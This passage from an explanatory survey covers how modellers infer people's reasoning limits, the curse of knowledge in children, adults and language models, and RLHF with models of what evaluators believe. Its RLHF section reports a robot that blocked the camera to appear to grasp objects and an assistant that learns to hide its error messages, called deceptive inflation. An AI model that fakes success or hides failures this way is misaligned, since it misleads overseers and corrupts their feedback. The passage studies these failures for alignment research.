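In the mazes, five agents looked ahead 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves. The method recovered these numbers almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model found no significant differences between the agents. But the agents were simulated using the same search procedure that the method assumes, so this was an easy test.

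The data for the colour game came from 948 games between people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. Calling a purple patch "blue" can be a good choice if another patch is also purple, but the speaker has to think about how the listener will interpret the word. According to the fitted model, the least successful pairs only described colours literally, while better pairs sometimes considered the listener. This is weak evidence about how the speakers thought, because a model without such reasoning predicted the colours almost as well, at 83.3%.

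The chess results are more convincing. The estimated budgets were higher for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move, as expected if the budgets measure how much players think. But estimating budgets improved predictions by only about half a percentage point.

Later work has extended the method to memory. *More Than Irrational* (2025) considers an AI assistant that knows its user's environment but not how limited the user's memory is. As the assistant watches the user act, it estimates both the user's memory capacity and current beliefs. It could therefore allow for someone like Carl, who worked out that the bus would take the long route but forgot that the long route would make it late. In simulations, the method accurately estimated the users' memory capacities.

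*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks reveal the most about a person's cognitive limits. In its task, a player sees a tree of hidden rewards, each worth −4, −2, 2 or 4. The player can uncover as many rewards as they like, paying 1 for each, and then chooses a path through the tree. Simulated players plan one, two or three moves ahead and remember only the last few rewards they uncovered.

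Dubey and colleagues compare trees of different shapes by their expected information gain. No tree was best for every purpose. The tree that gives the most information on average need not be the one that gives the most accurate estimates, or the most efficient. The calculation is slow because it requires simulating many players on every tree and working out what each one's behaviour would reveal. A neural network trained to approximate these results ranked the trees in nearly the same order with much less computation.

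### When the modeller is wrong about goals

To estimate a person's reasoning from their behaviour, a modeller needs some idea of what the person wants. Suppose the modeller thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann can work out that the bus will be late. If she can, and she wants to be on time, she will leave home early with probability 0.9. Otherwise the probability is 0.1. This morning she leaves at her usual time.

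If the modeller is sure that Ann wants to be on time, the chance that she can work it out falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the modeller thinks she is equally likely to want to be on time or not to mind being late, it falls only to 0.36. If the modeller is sure that she does not mind, her behaviour is no evidence of whether she can work it out, and the chance stays at 0.5.

If a modeller is wrong about what someone wants, more observations can make the estimate of that person's reasoning worse. Suppose Ann does not mind being late, and leaves at her usual time on three mornings when the bridge is closed. A modeller who is sure she wants to be on time will put the chance that she can work out the delay at only about 0.1%. Conversely, someone who always leaves early out of habit will look like a good reasoner.

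A modeller who overlooks the limits on someone's reasoning may be wrong about their goals. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. No fixed preference can explain both choices if the agent searches perfectly, but a preference for orange explains both if it looks only a few moves ahead. The modeller can then help by telling the agent which way to turn first. A developer can make the same mistake when inferring an evaluator's values from their ratings.

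*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) proposes that future work estimate people's preferences and depth of reasoning together. Two people who care equally about others but consider different numbers of layers of belief will tend to make different choices in games where players take turns.

The modeller can separate the two explanations of Ann's behaviour by changing how much she has to work out while keeping the consequences the same. One morning someone tells her only that the bridge is closed, and another morning that the bus will be late. If she leaves early only on the second morning, she probably wants to be on time but did not work out the delay on the first. If she leaves at her usual time on both, she probably does not mind being late, and the modeller has learned little about her reasoning.

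## How well do people and language models judge what someone else has worked out?

People and language models both tend to credit others with their own knowledge, though not in every task. Young children often make the opposite mistake, denying that someone could have worked out a fact without seeing it. Language models tested in 2025 and 2026 mostly underestimated how hard people find exam questions, and often answered too well when playing a weak student. Many tests of language models don't measure how well they judge what someone has worked out, because the questions are about what a character saw or heard rather than what the character concluded from it.

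### Children who overlook inference

In 1987, Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer ran the best-known experiment on whether children recognise that other people can know things by inference. *Problems with the Seeing = Knowing Rule* (Friedman, Griffin and colleagues, 2003) describes it. An observer saw a transparent container of balls that were all the same colour, heard that one of them would go into a bag, and left before it was moved. When the observer came back, a child had to say whether the observer knew the colour of the ball in the bag. Children under six wrongly said no, although they could infer the colour when they took the observer's place.

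These children know the observer's premises and can draw the conclusion themselves, but they don't expect the observer to draw it. A modeller who made this mistake about Ann would assume she believes only her three premises.

Other studies also found that children have difficulty recognising inference as a source of knowledge. Miller, Hardin and Montgomery (2003), in *Young Children's Understanding of the Conditions for Knowledge Acquisition*, compared perception, communication and inference in three studies of children aged four, six and eight. Perception was the easiest source to understand and inference the hardest. Pillow, Hill and Boyce (2000), in *Understanding Inference as a Source of Knowledge*, ran three experiments in which a puppet looked at a toy, inferred its colour or guessed. Most four- to six-year-olds did not rate the puppet as more certain after looking or inferring than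 after guessing, but most eight- and nine-year-olds did.

One explanation is that young children follow a rule that only seeing something or being told about it leads to knowing it. Friedman and colleagues argue against this, partly because children make the reverse error in another experiment. A toy cupboard has two red drawers and a green one, and one of the red drawers contains chocolate. An observer who did not see the chocolate being put away is told only that it is in "the red drawer". Until about the age of six, children wrongly say that the observer knows where the chocolate is. The observer gets an indirect or incomplete message in both experiments, so a simple rule about seeing and being told should produce the same answer each time. Friedman and colleagues think that children misjudge how much a message reveals.

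Their own experiment, with 72 children aged three to five, also counts against the rule. A puppet watched a toy go under one box and then under another, then briefly left the room. The main analysis covered the 29 children who had correctly answered a question about a false belief and knew where the toys really were. Of these, 15 wrongly said that the puppet did not know where the toy was, and correctly said so in two other tasks where the puppet did not know. Only six got all three tasks right.

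The age at which children recognise that someone else has made an inference also depends on how hard the inference is. Some children attribute easy inferences to story characters before they turn five. A modeller therefore can't correct for errors in young children's judgements by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

### The curse of knowledge

The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber introduced the term "curse of knowledge" in 1989 for a bias they found in adults. They showed students companies' actual earnings and asked them to estimate what other students, who had not seen those figures, had predicted. The estimates were biased towards the actual earnings, although the students had a financial reason to ignore those figures. When students traded assets whose value depended on the uninformed predictions, the market reduced the bias by about half.

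Psychologists later reported a similar bias in adults' judgements about where someone with a false belief will look for an object. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated that work with larger samples in 2014 and found a much smaller effect. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) point out that adults and older children pass the standard false-belief tests, but that even adults' own knowledge can distort their understanding of others' beliefs. Tests with only right and wrong answers can miss this distortion.

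Children show the bias too. According to *Conceptual perspective taking* (1988), children from about four to six tend to act as if anyone who sees part of an object knows, as they do, what it is. In *Social Engagement Leads 2-Year-Olds to Overestimate Others' Knowledge* (Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2011), two-year-olds shared two objects with an adult and then played with a third that the adult could not see. The children could overestimate what the adult knew if the adult stayed nearby or kept talking to them.

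In these studies, the informed person has seen something the other has not. The case is slightly different when a modeller has worked out that Ann's bus will be late, because Ann has the same evidence and lacks only the conclusion. The bias seems likely to carry over, since a conclusion often looks obvious once someone has reached it, but the experiments on hidden earnings and hidden objects don't test this directly.

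### What a pause reveals

How long someone takes to answer can help correct these errors. Emory Richardson and Frank Keil reported in 2022 that children use response time to judge the source, quality and complexity of a person's knowledge. Marlene Berke and Julian Jara-Ettinger treat such judgements as inferences about what thinking would have required a pause of that length.

Suppose a modeller asks Ann whether the bus will be late, and she says yes. The modeller thinks she is equally likely to have worked this out earlier or to be working it out now. If she already had the answer, she would reply within a second 80% of the time, and if she had to infer it, only 10% of the time. After a quick yes, the chance that she had already worked it out is

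> (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

It is about 0.18 after a slow yes. The modeller can't distinguish the two cases from the word "yes" alone, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know whether Ann has already planned to leave early.

The modeller has to know what else could have caused the delay. Ann may pause because she is distracted or choosing her words, and she may answer quickly because she is guessing. The differences in time between inferences can also be small. In Marcus and Rips's experiments, people took on average about one second longer over modus tollens than over modus ponens, so a single response time is weak evidence of which rule someone used.

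*The Quantity-Competence Presumption* reports that children infer how much a speaker knows from how much information the speaker provides. One of its studies controlled for length by including tautologies and redundant statements, and length alone could not explain the children's judgements. It remains unclear whether children understand why an informative speaker is likely to know more, or just associate more information with more knowledge.

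### Models that expected people to calculate

Work on what language models assume about human reasoning predates the current models. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

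In the simplest theory, a perfectly rational player always takes the gamble with the higher expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote out its reasoning before answering, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with what people chose. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people chose.

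The direction of the error depended on how the models answered. Without written reasoning, their predictions were noisy and matched neither people nor the rule well, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes ignored the probabilities. The gambles are also an indirect test of whether a model overestimates people's reasoning, because someone who turns down the gamble with the higher expected value may have calculated it correctly and still preferred the safer option.

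Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 cases in which a person had chosen one set of objects over others, and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated with human participants' answers at 0.97. People, too, interpret others' choices as more rational than they are, so the models shared a human error. A developer who checks a model's predictions by asking people whether they sound plausible may therefore miss the wrong ones.

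### Predicting which questions people find hard

Exam questions are a more direct test, because examiners know how many students got each one wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, showed 21 models more than 4,000 questions from four sources: the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models saw the correct answers and estimated how difficult each question was for students.

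Li and colleagues scored how well each model ranked the questions by difficulty, with 1 meaning a perfect match with the students' results and 0 meaning no relationship. The models averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while the newer and generally more capable GPT-5 scored 0.34. The models agreed with each other more than with the students.

The models' estimates of difficulty were also biased in a way that this score can't detect, because it depends only on their order. The estimates clustered in a narrow range and were too low, so the models overestimated how well students would do. One possible reason is that many questions that were hard for students were easy for the models. Among the third of questions that students found hardest, more than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of those in medicine and 32% of those in SAT mathematics.

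GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Li and colleagues also raised GPT-5's score to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's to 0.51 by asking each model to make its estimates as a weak, an average and a strong student as well as in its own role, then averaging the four. They attribute the gain to noise cancelling out, because no single role helped reliably. They did not give the models examples of real students' mistakes, which might have helped more.

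### Playing a less able student

Another approach is to ask a model to answer as a weak student instead of predicting that student's answers. When Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the SAT mathematics questions right when answering as itself and 91.4% when answering as a weak student. On the SAT reading questions, it did slightly better as a weak student.

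The instructions said little about what a weak student is like, which may be part of the problem. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) describes a test in which the models had to play fourth- and fifth-grade students who lacked particular skills. A Claude model suppressed these skills consistently and got no questions right in one skill area. A DeepSeek model still solved a substantial share of the problems it was supposed to fail. GPT-4o suppressed some skills well but scored 38% and 31% on two it should have lacked. So some models can hold back a skill when told which one, but predicting a real student also requires finding out which skills the student lacks.

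Staying in character is harder in a conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 transcripts of teachers practising on simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil remarks in total. Each pupil's profile listed what the child knew, how the child reasoned and which misconceptions the child should keep. GPT-4o played the pupils in one lesson and GPT-5.3-chat played them in the other two.

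When a pupil departed from its profile, it was more often too able than not able enough. It showed knowledge or used methods beyond the profile in 37% of the violations in a lesson on addition, 67% in one on subtraction and 55% in one on identifying a substance. In another 8% to 12%, it noticed its own misconception or learned from the teacher when it was supposed to do neither. The bias was much weaker in the addition lesson, where the two kinds together made up less than half of the violations.

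Xu and colleagues chose transcripts that contained at least one violation, so these figures don't show how often models fail. The same applies to their second experiment, which took cases where GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much ability and tested whether it would do so again:

| What the model received | Subtraction | Identifying a substance |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's last question alone | 62% | 22% |
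| The question, with the earlier conversation in its instructions | 90% | 47% |
| The question, after the original conversation turn by turn | 88% | 37% |
| The question, after a new version of the conversation with its own replies | 70% | 33% |

A single question can make a model seem better at playing a pupil than it would be in a real lesson. More capable models generally repeated the error less often. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single questions than without it, but worse in conversations.

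*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also finds that models struggle to "unknow" things. They reproduce many typical human false beliefs and faulty methods, but usually less often than people do. One remedy the paper proposes is to have a second model estimate the probability that someone with a given background would know a fact or method. The first model would then use the fact or method with that probability. This would help only if the second model's estimates were accurate, and the exam results suggest they may not be.

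A language model's own answers are no substitute for estimates of what a person has worked out. Bini et al. (2026) gave language models many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Large advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, although more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do. If we use such a model to stand in for a person, we will probably overestimate how well the person reasons about evidence.

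### Who saw what

To judge what someone has worked out, a modeller first needs to know what information the person had. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, offer a theory of how people judge this. In their theory, an observer infers what Sam believes is in a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" from what information she encountered, in what order, from whom and how credible it was. If Sam has seen only the label, she believes the bag contains chocolate, but if a trusted friend has told her to ignore the label, she believes it contains popcorn. From a similar history for Ann, the modeller could learn that she has heard about the bridge, but not whether she has thought about the bus.

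Language models can identify what someone has access to and still fail to act on that knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters in scenes where, for example, two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror. The character knows no Spanish, but the model understands the sentence. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang pairs each scene with a twin that has a different hidden fact, and subtracts the share of replies that mention the twin's fact from the share that mention the real one.

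Among 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech out of earshot. Most of these models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could understand or hear. Five of six proprietary models rarely made the mistake. The difference was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and at most 9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points in one version of the language test, but only 3 with more reasoning effort. Some of the good results depended on the format of the input. Gemini 3.1 Pro's difference for unheard speech rose from 0 to 21 points after changes to the layout, the character description and the wording.

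Zhang found that the mistakes stop if the model receives only what the character can observe. This solution doesn't work for mistakes about what a character has inferred. A developer can remove the Spanish sentence from the input, but removing the conclusion that Ann's bus will be late doesn't help, because the model can derive it again from Ann's premises, which have to stay in the input.

### Perfect scores for perfect reasoners

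Some tests with nested beliefs are also mainly about access. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 questions about stories in which characters enter and leave rooms, move objects and talk in private. A question might ask where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks Jacob thinks an object is. When GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning, it correctly answered all the questions without nesting, 89% at depth one, 60% at depth two, and about 70% at depths three and four. Gemini 3 Flash got 92% right overall, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

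Lei and colleagues then had the models construct each point of view in turn:

1. Record every event in the story and where everything is after it.
2. Remove what Elizabeth could not observe, and assume that she goes on believing whatever she last had reason to believe.
3. Starting from Elizabeth's version of the story, do the same for Isabella, and then for Jacob.
4. Read the answer from the last version.

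With this procedure, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly. But Lei and colleagues prove that the points of view it constructs obey the K axiom, so every character's beliefs are closed under modus ponens. If such a point of view contains Ann's three premises, she believes r, and with two thousand linked conditionals she would believe the last conclusion too. A model can therefore score perfectly on these stories while treating every character as logically omniscient.

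Epistemic puzzles, such as the muddy children, do require inference. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models 1,400 puzzles with ten characters each. Some used familiar stories like the muddy children, and others used new ones, such as gymnasts who know everyone's qualifying result except their own. In the symmetric puzzles, each character sees all the others. In the asymmetric ones, each sees a random selection of them. The table gives the results for the four models that did well on the standard muddy children puzzle, as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

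| Model | Familiar story, symmetric | New story, symmetric | Familiar story, asymmetric | New story, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The new stories made little difference in the symmetric puzzles, so the models had not just memorised the old ones. But these puzzles have a shortcut. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children will know they are muddy after k − q + 1 questions, and a model can apply this formula without considering what anyone thinks. The models scored lower on the asymmetric puzzles, which have no such formula. This suggests that they had relied on a familiar pattern, although the asymmetric puzzles are also harder. The other five models, including Claude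 Opus 4.6, scored at about chance even on the standard puzzle. The instructions told every model to answer before explaining, which may have disadvantaged models that do not reason beforehand.

Even a model that solved all these puzzles might be bad at predicting people. The puzzles' answers assume that every character reasons perfectly, so a model that assumes the same of real people would be wrong about most of them on the harder problems. In Minculescu's experiment, students solved only 2% of the birthday puzzles at depth four. A model asked to predict their answers should usually predict a wrong answer, and would do better still if it predicted which wrong answer they gave.

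## What can be learned from an evaluator who has not seen what the evidence implies?

A developer can recover an evaluator's values from mistaken ratings only by knowing what the evaluator believed about each thing they rated, and only if those beliefs differ enough between ratings to separate one value from another. Suppose Ann rates a travel assistant that tells her to take the bus. She knows all three premises about the bridge and the bus but has not put them together, so she expects to arrive on time and rates the advice highly. A developer who assumes she expected to be late will conclude that she does not mind being late, while one who knows what she expected can conclude that she likes being on time.

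### Approval goes to what the evaluator thinks happened

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to teach simulated robots to move and to train systems on Atari games. The method has three steps:

1. People compare two short clips of the system's behaviour and say which they prefer.
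2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people prefer.
3. The system practises and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores from the reward model.

The second step needs an assumption about how preferences depend on values. A common one is the Boltzmann model, which takes this form for two clips:

> P(the person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(a) − G(b))))

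Here G(a) is the total value to the person of what happens in clip a, and β measures how reliably they choose the better clip. If both clips have the same value, the probability that they choose a is 50%. If β is 1 and a is better by 2, it is 88%. When people see everything that matters and choose in this way, enough comparisons determine G except for a constant added to every clip's value, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

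Human evaluators sometimes miss things that matter. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. People watching the video approved, and their approval trained the robot to keep doing this. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as a visual cue.

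The people who approved knew what they wanted but were mistaken about what had happened. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore propose treating the approval as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the developer knows that the evaluator thought the robot had grasped the ball, the high rating is evidence that grasping is good, but not that hovering in front of the camera is.

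### Feedback as believed features

Extra lines on the screen helped because the video left something out. But an evaluator can also be wrong when everything is visible. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof that the evaluator can read in full but is not competent to check.

To cover both cases, they use a belief model, a formal account of what an evaluator takes an observation to show. It has these parts:

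- **Features** are the properties the evaluator cares about, such as whether a proof is tidy and whether it is correct.
- **The true feature function** gives the strength of each feature in anything the system might do. Lang and Forré call this function the evaluator's ontology, although the evaluator may be unable to compute it.
- **Feature beliefs** give the strength that the evaluator takes each feature to have after seeing a particular observation.
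- **Permitted values** are the values that the developer considers possible for the features before looking at any feedback.

The evaluator's actual values are what the developer wants to find. They appear in two equations:

> true value = sum over features of (true strength × value of the feature)

> feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × value of the feature)

The developer looks for values that make the second equation match the feedback, then uses them in the first. This works only because the same values appear in both.

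In their main theory, Lang and Forré assume for simplicity that evaluators can state a score. In practice, evaluators usually make comparisons, which provide less information. For instance, if both proofs in a comparison seem tidy, we can't learn from the evaluator's choice how much they value tidiness.

### Tidy proofs and correct proofs

Suppose an evaluator gives a proof 1 point for being tidy and 5 more for being correct. The evaluator can spot a mistake in a short proof but cannot follow a long one, and assumes that every tidy long proof is correct.

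| Proof | True features (tidy, correct) | Believed features | True value | Score from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, tidy and correct | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Long, tidy and wrong | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 6 |
| Short, tidy and wrong | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Let t be the value of tidiness and c the value of correctness. Suppose the developer has only the two long proofs, knows that the second is wrong, and assumes that the evaluator knows this too. The developer then gets t + c = 6 from the first proof and t = 6 from the second, so c = 0. A system trained on these values would be rewarded for writing tidy proofs but would gain nothing from making them correct.

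A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs gets t + c = 6 from both proofs. This avoids the false conclusion but leaves many possible values for t and c, such as 1 and 5, 6 and 0, or even 10 and −4. In the last case, a tidy proof is worth 10 with a mistake and 6 without one, so training would encourage the system to put mistakes in.

The evaluator sees that the short proof is tidy but wrong and gives it 1 point, so t = 1 and c = 5. The developer can now work out that the long wrong proof is worth 1 point to the evaluator, even though the evaluator gave it 6.

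Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of differences between the true value function and each value function that fits the same feedback. With feedback on only the long proofs, the developer can add any amount k to t and subtract it from c without changing any predicted score. The true value of a tidy, correct proof stays the same, but the value of a tidy, wrong proof changes by k, so the ambiguity affects the proofs that the evaluator misjudges.

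A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity. One test is whether every combination of true features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes in. This condition holds with all three proofs. An untidy, correct proof has features (0, 1), which is (1, 1) minus (1, 0). Its value is therefore 6 − 1 = 5, even if the evaluator has never recognised such a proof.

Prior knowledge can replace extra ratings. If the developer already knows that this evaluator values correctness five times as much as tidiness, then t + 5t = 6, and the ratings of the long proofs alone give the right answer.

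Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator rates four blocks of computer code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes that a flaw is present, the scores don't show whether the evaluator likes or dislikes flaws. Adding a block in which the evaluator notices a flaw removes this ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misjudges the block with the missed flaw.

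Evaluators can miss some mistakes, as long as they sometimes catch each kind. If a system can make an error that no evaluator ever recognises, we cannot learn from their scores how bad they would consider it. The method also assumes that a mistake in a short proof matters as much to the evaluator as one in a long proof. That is plausible for mathematics, but a security flaw obvious enough to notice may differ from a hidden one in ways the evaluator cares about.

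The developer's knowledge of the beliefs also has to be fairly accurate, especially when the evaluator is unsure. Suppose the evaluator believes the short proof is correct with strength 0.9. The score is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the developer thinks the strength is 0.8, the equations are t + c = 6 and t + 0.8c = 5.5, which give t = 3.5 and c = 2.5. An error of 0.1 has halved the apparent value of correctness. The same error distorts the result much less when the evaluator is certain that the short proof is wrong. A developer who puts the strength at 0.1 instead of 0 gets a value of about 5.6 for correctness.

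### An earlier model with probabilities over events

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) had represented evaluators differently. In its model, the evaluator sees an observation, assigns a probability to every sequence of states that might have produced it, and judges the observation by the expected value over those sequences. Standard training treats that judgement as a response to what really happened, so it rewards the system for whatever looks best to the evaluator.

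One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5 to the evaluator, a hidden failure −6, and not attempting the installation 0. When the log is silent, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 50% chance that it did not try. The expected value of a silent log is then

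> 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3

This is better than −5, so the evaluator prefers the silent log and the assistant learns to hide its failures. If the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, the silent log would be worth −5.4, and an honest error message would be better.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system improves its apparent performance by increasing how much the evaluator overrates it. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the system performs worse to stop the evaluator from underrating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the evaluator would rather not read, because the evaluator suspects that an empty log means the assistant did nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that when each course of events always produces the same observation, any suboptimal behaviour that standard training favours over the best behaviour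 must show at least one of these failures compared with the best behaviour.

Lang and colleagues also tested training that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account. In four small simulated cases, standard training never found the best behaviour, and training with the correct beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the feedback gives only an average of the two outcomes' values, much as the long proofs gave only a sum. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

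The 2024 model is hard to apply to real tasks because there are too many sequences of states. If a system can be in any of ten states at each of twenty steps, there may be 10²⁰ sequences. Lang and colleagues suggested features as a better starting point, since nobody forms beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment.

Sequences of states also have the same weakness as possible worlds. An evaluator who reads every line of a wrong proof has seen the whole sequence, and the proof is wrong in every possible sequence that contains those lines. To represent the evaluator's belief that the proof is correct, the 2024 model would have to give probability to a sequence with different lines, as if the evaluator had misread the page. A feature belief can record that the evaluator takes the proof to be correct, just as the list of sentences at an impossible world can include a conclusion whether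 or not logic allows it.

### Working with the wrong features

The developer may not know which features the evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that this need not matter if the developer's model covers the evaluator's. This means that for any values the evaluator's model allows its features to take, the features in the developer's model can be given values that produce the same true values and the same feedback.

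Suppose the developer has never thought of tidiness as a feature and instead uses clear notation, good layout and correctness. If tidiness is the average of notation and layout, the developer can match the results of the evaluator's own model by giving notation and layout a value of 0.5 each and correctness a value of 5. The averaging must hold for beliefs as well as facts. When the evaluator thinks a proof is tidy, the average of the strengths that the developer ascribes for notation and layout must agree with that belief.

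If a covering model is complete, the developer can use it to find the true value function without identifying the evaluator's own features. But a covering model can leave more ambiguity than the original. For example, if every proof the evaluator rates has both clear notation and good layout, or neither, the developer learns only that the values of these two features add up to 1. To remove the ambiguity, the developer needs another rating, of a proof with clear notation and poor layout.

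Restricting the permitted values can also help. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The evaluator looks from below and cannot tell some arrangements from their mirror images. If the developer allows mirror images to have different values, pressing the button could be good in one arrangement and equally bad in its mirror image, and the evaluator's feedback would not show it. Assuming that the evaluator does not care about orientation removes this ambiguity.

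For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on a wide range of data. As it reads a text, such a model produces long lists of internal numbers. Several lines of research suggest that human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers, so a suitable translation between the model's features and the evaluator's may exist, and the developer need not write it down. The proposal works like this:

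1. Give the evaluator's observations to a version of the model that has the evaluator's blind spots, and treat its internal numbers as the believed features.
2. Find weights for these numbers that reproduce the evaluator's scores.
3. Give a full record of the system's behaviour to a capable version of the model, and treat its internal numbers as the true features.
4. Apply the same weights to these numbers to estimate the true value.

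In the proof example, the first version should represent the long wrong proof as tidy and correct, and the second as tidy and wrong. With weights of 1 and 5, the final estimate is 1.

The hard part is producing a version of the model that misses what the evaluator misses. If the evaluator only lacks information, the developer can use the capable model and show it only what the evaluator saw. If the evaluator sees the whole proof but misses the mistake, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version.

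There are good reasons to doubt all of these. A model told to think like a person may change what it writes without changing its internal numbers, as Lang and Forré acknowledge. Language models playing weak students also tend to show knowledge they are supposed to lack. An earlier version of a model may be less capable overall but miss different mistakes than people do. If the simulated evaluator notices the mistake in the long proof, the procedure will pair the features (1, 0) with a score of 6, as did the developer who assumed the evaluator knew the proof was wrong. Lang and Forré present the proposal as a preliminary idea for others to test and call the simulation of beliefs its most speculative part.

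### Beliefs about what the system can do

Evaluators also have beliefs about what a system will do after the clip ends. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff, which saves time worth 10 points, but a crash would lose 100. Someone who thinks the car has a 5% chance of crashing there expects to lose 5 points, so they prefer the short road. Someone who puts the chance at 20% expects to lose 20, so they prefer a longer, safer road. They have the same values, but a developer who ignores their beliefs will conclude that the second person cares more about safety.

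Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied how such beliefs affect training. They simulated an agent crossing a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and a simulated evaluator compared its routes while assuming some rate of random moves, which could be wrong. The table shows the average return after training, where higher is better:

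| Rate the evaluator assumed | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Assuming the agent's actual error rate gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was an actual rate of 0.1, where the evaluator did better by assuming a perfect agent. Evaluators who underestimated a clumsy agent's error rate preferred routes close to the cliffs, and the agent then often fell off.

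Dandekar and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss in a simplified setting, where evaluators never choose at random and the agent learns a separate action for each situation. If an evaluator's estimate of how well an action will turn out differs from the ideal by at most δ, the agent's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5.

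An experiment with a simulated self-driving car tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis included 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either.

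The crash video might have made people care more about safety in general, without changing what they thought of this car. Dandekar and colleagues tried to check this by asking participants which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 rated the comments of those who had seen the crash as less favourable about the car's safety. This suggests that their beliefs about the car had changed, but does not rule out that their values changed too. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on less confident answers is unknown.

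Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators a representative sample of the current system's behaviour before they judge it, because a developer could steer people's preferences by showing a sample that hid the failures.

### Answers that the evaluator would have given

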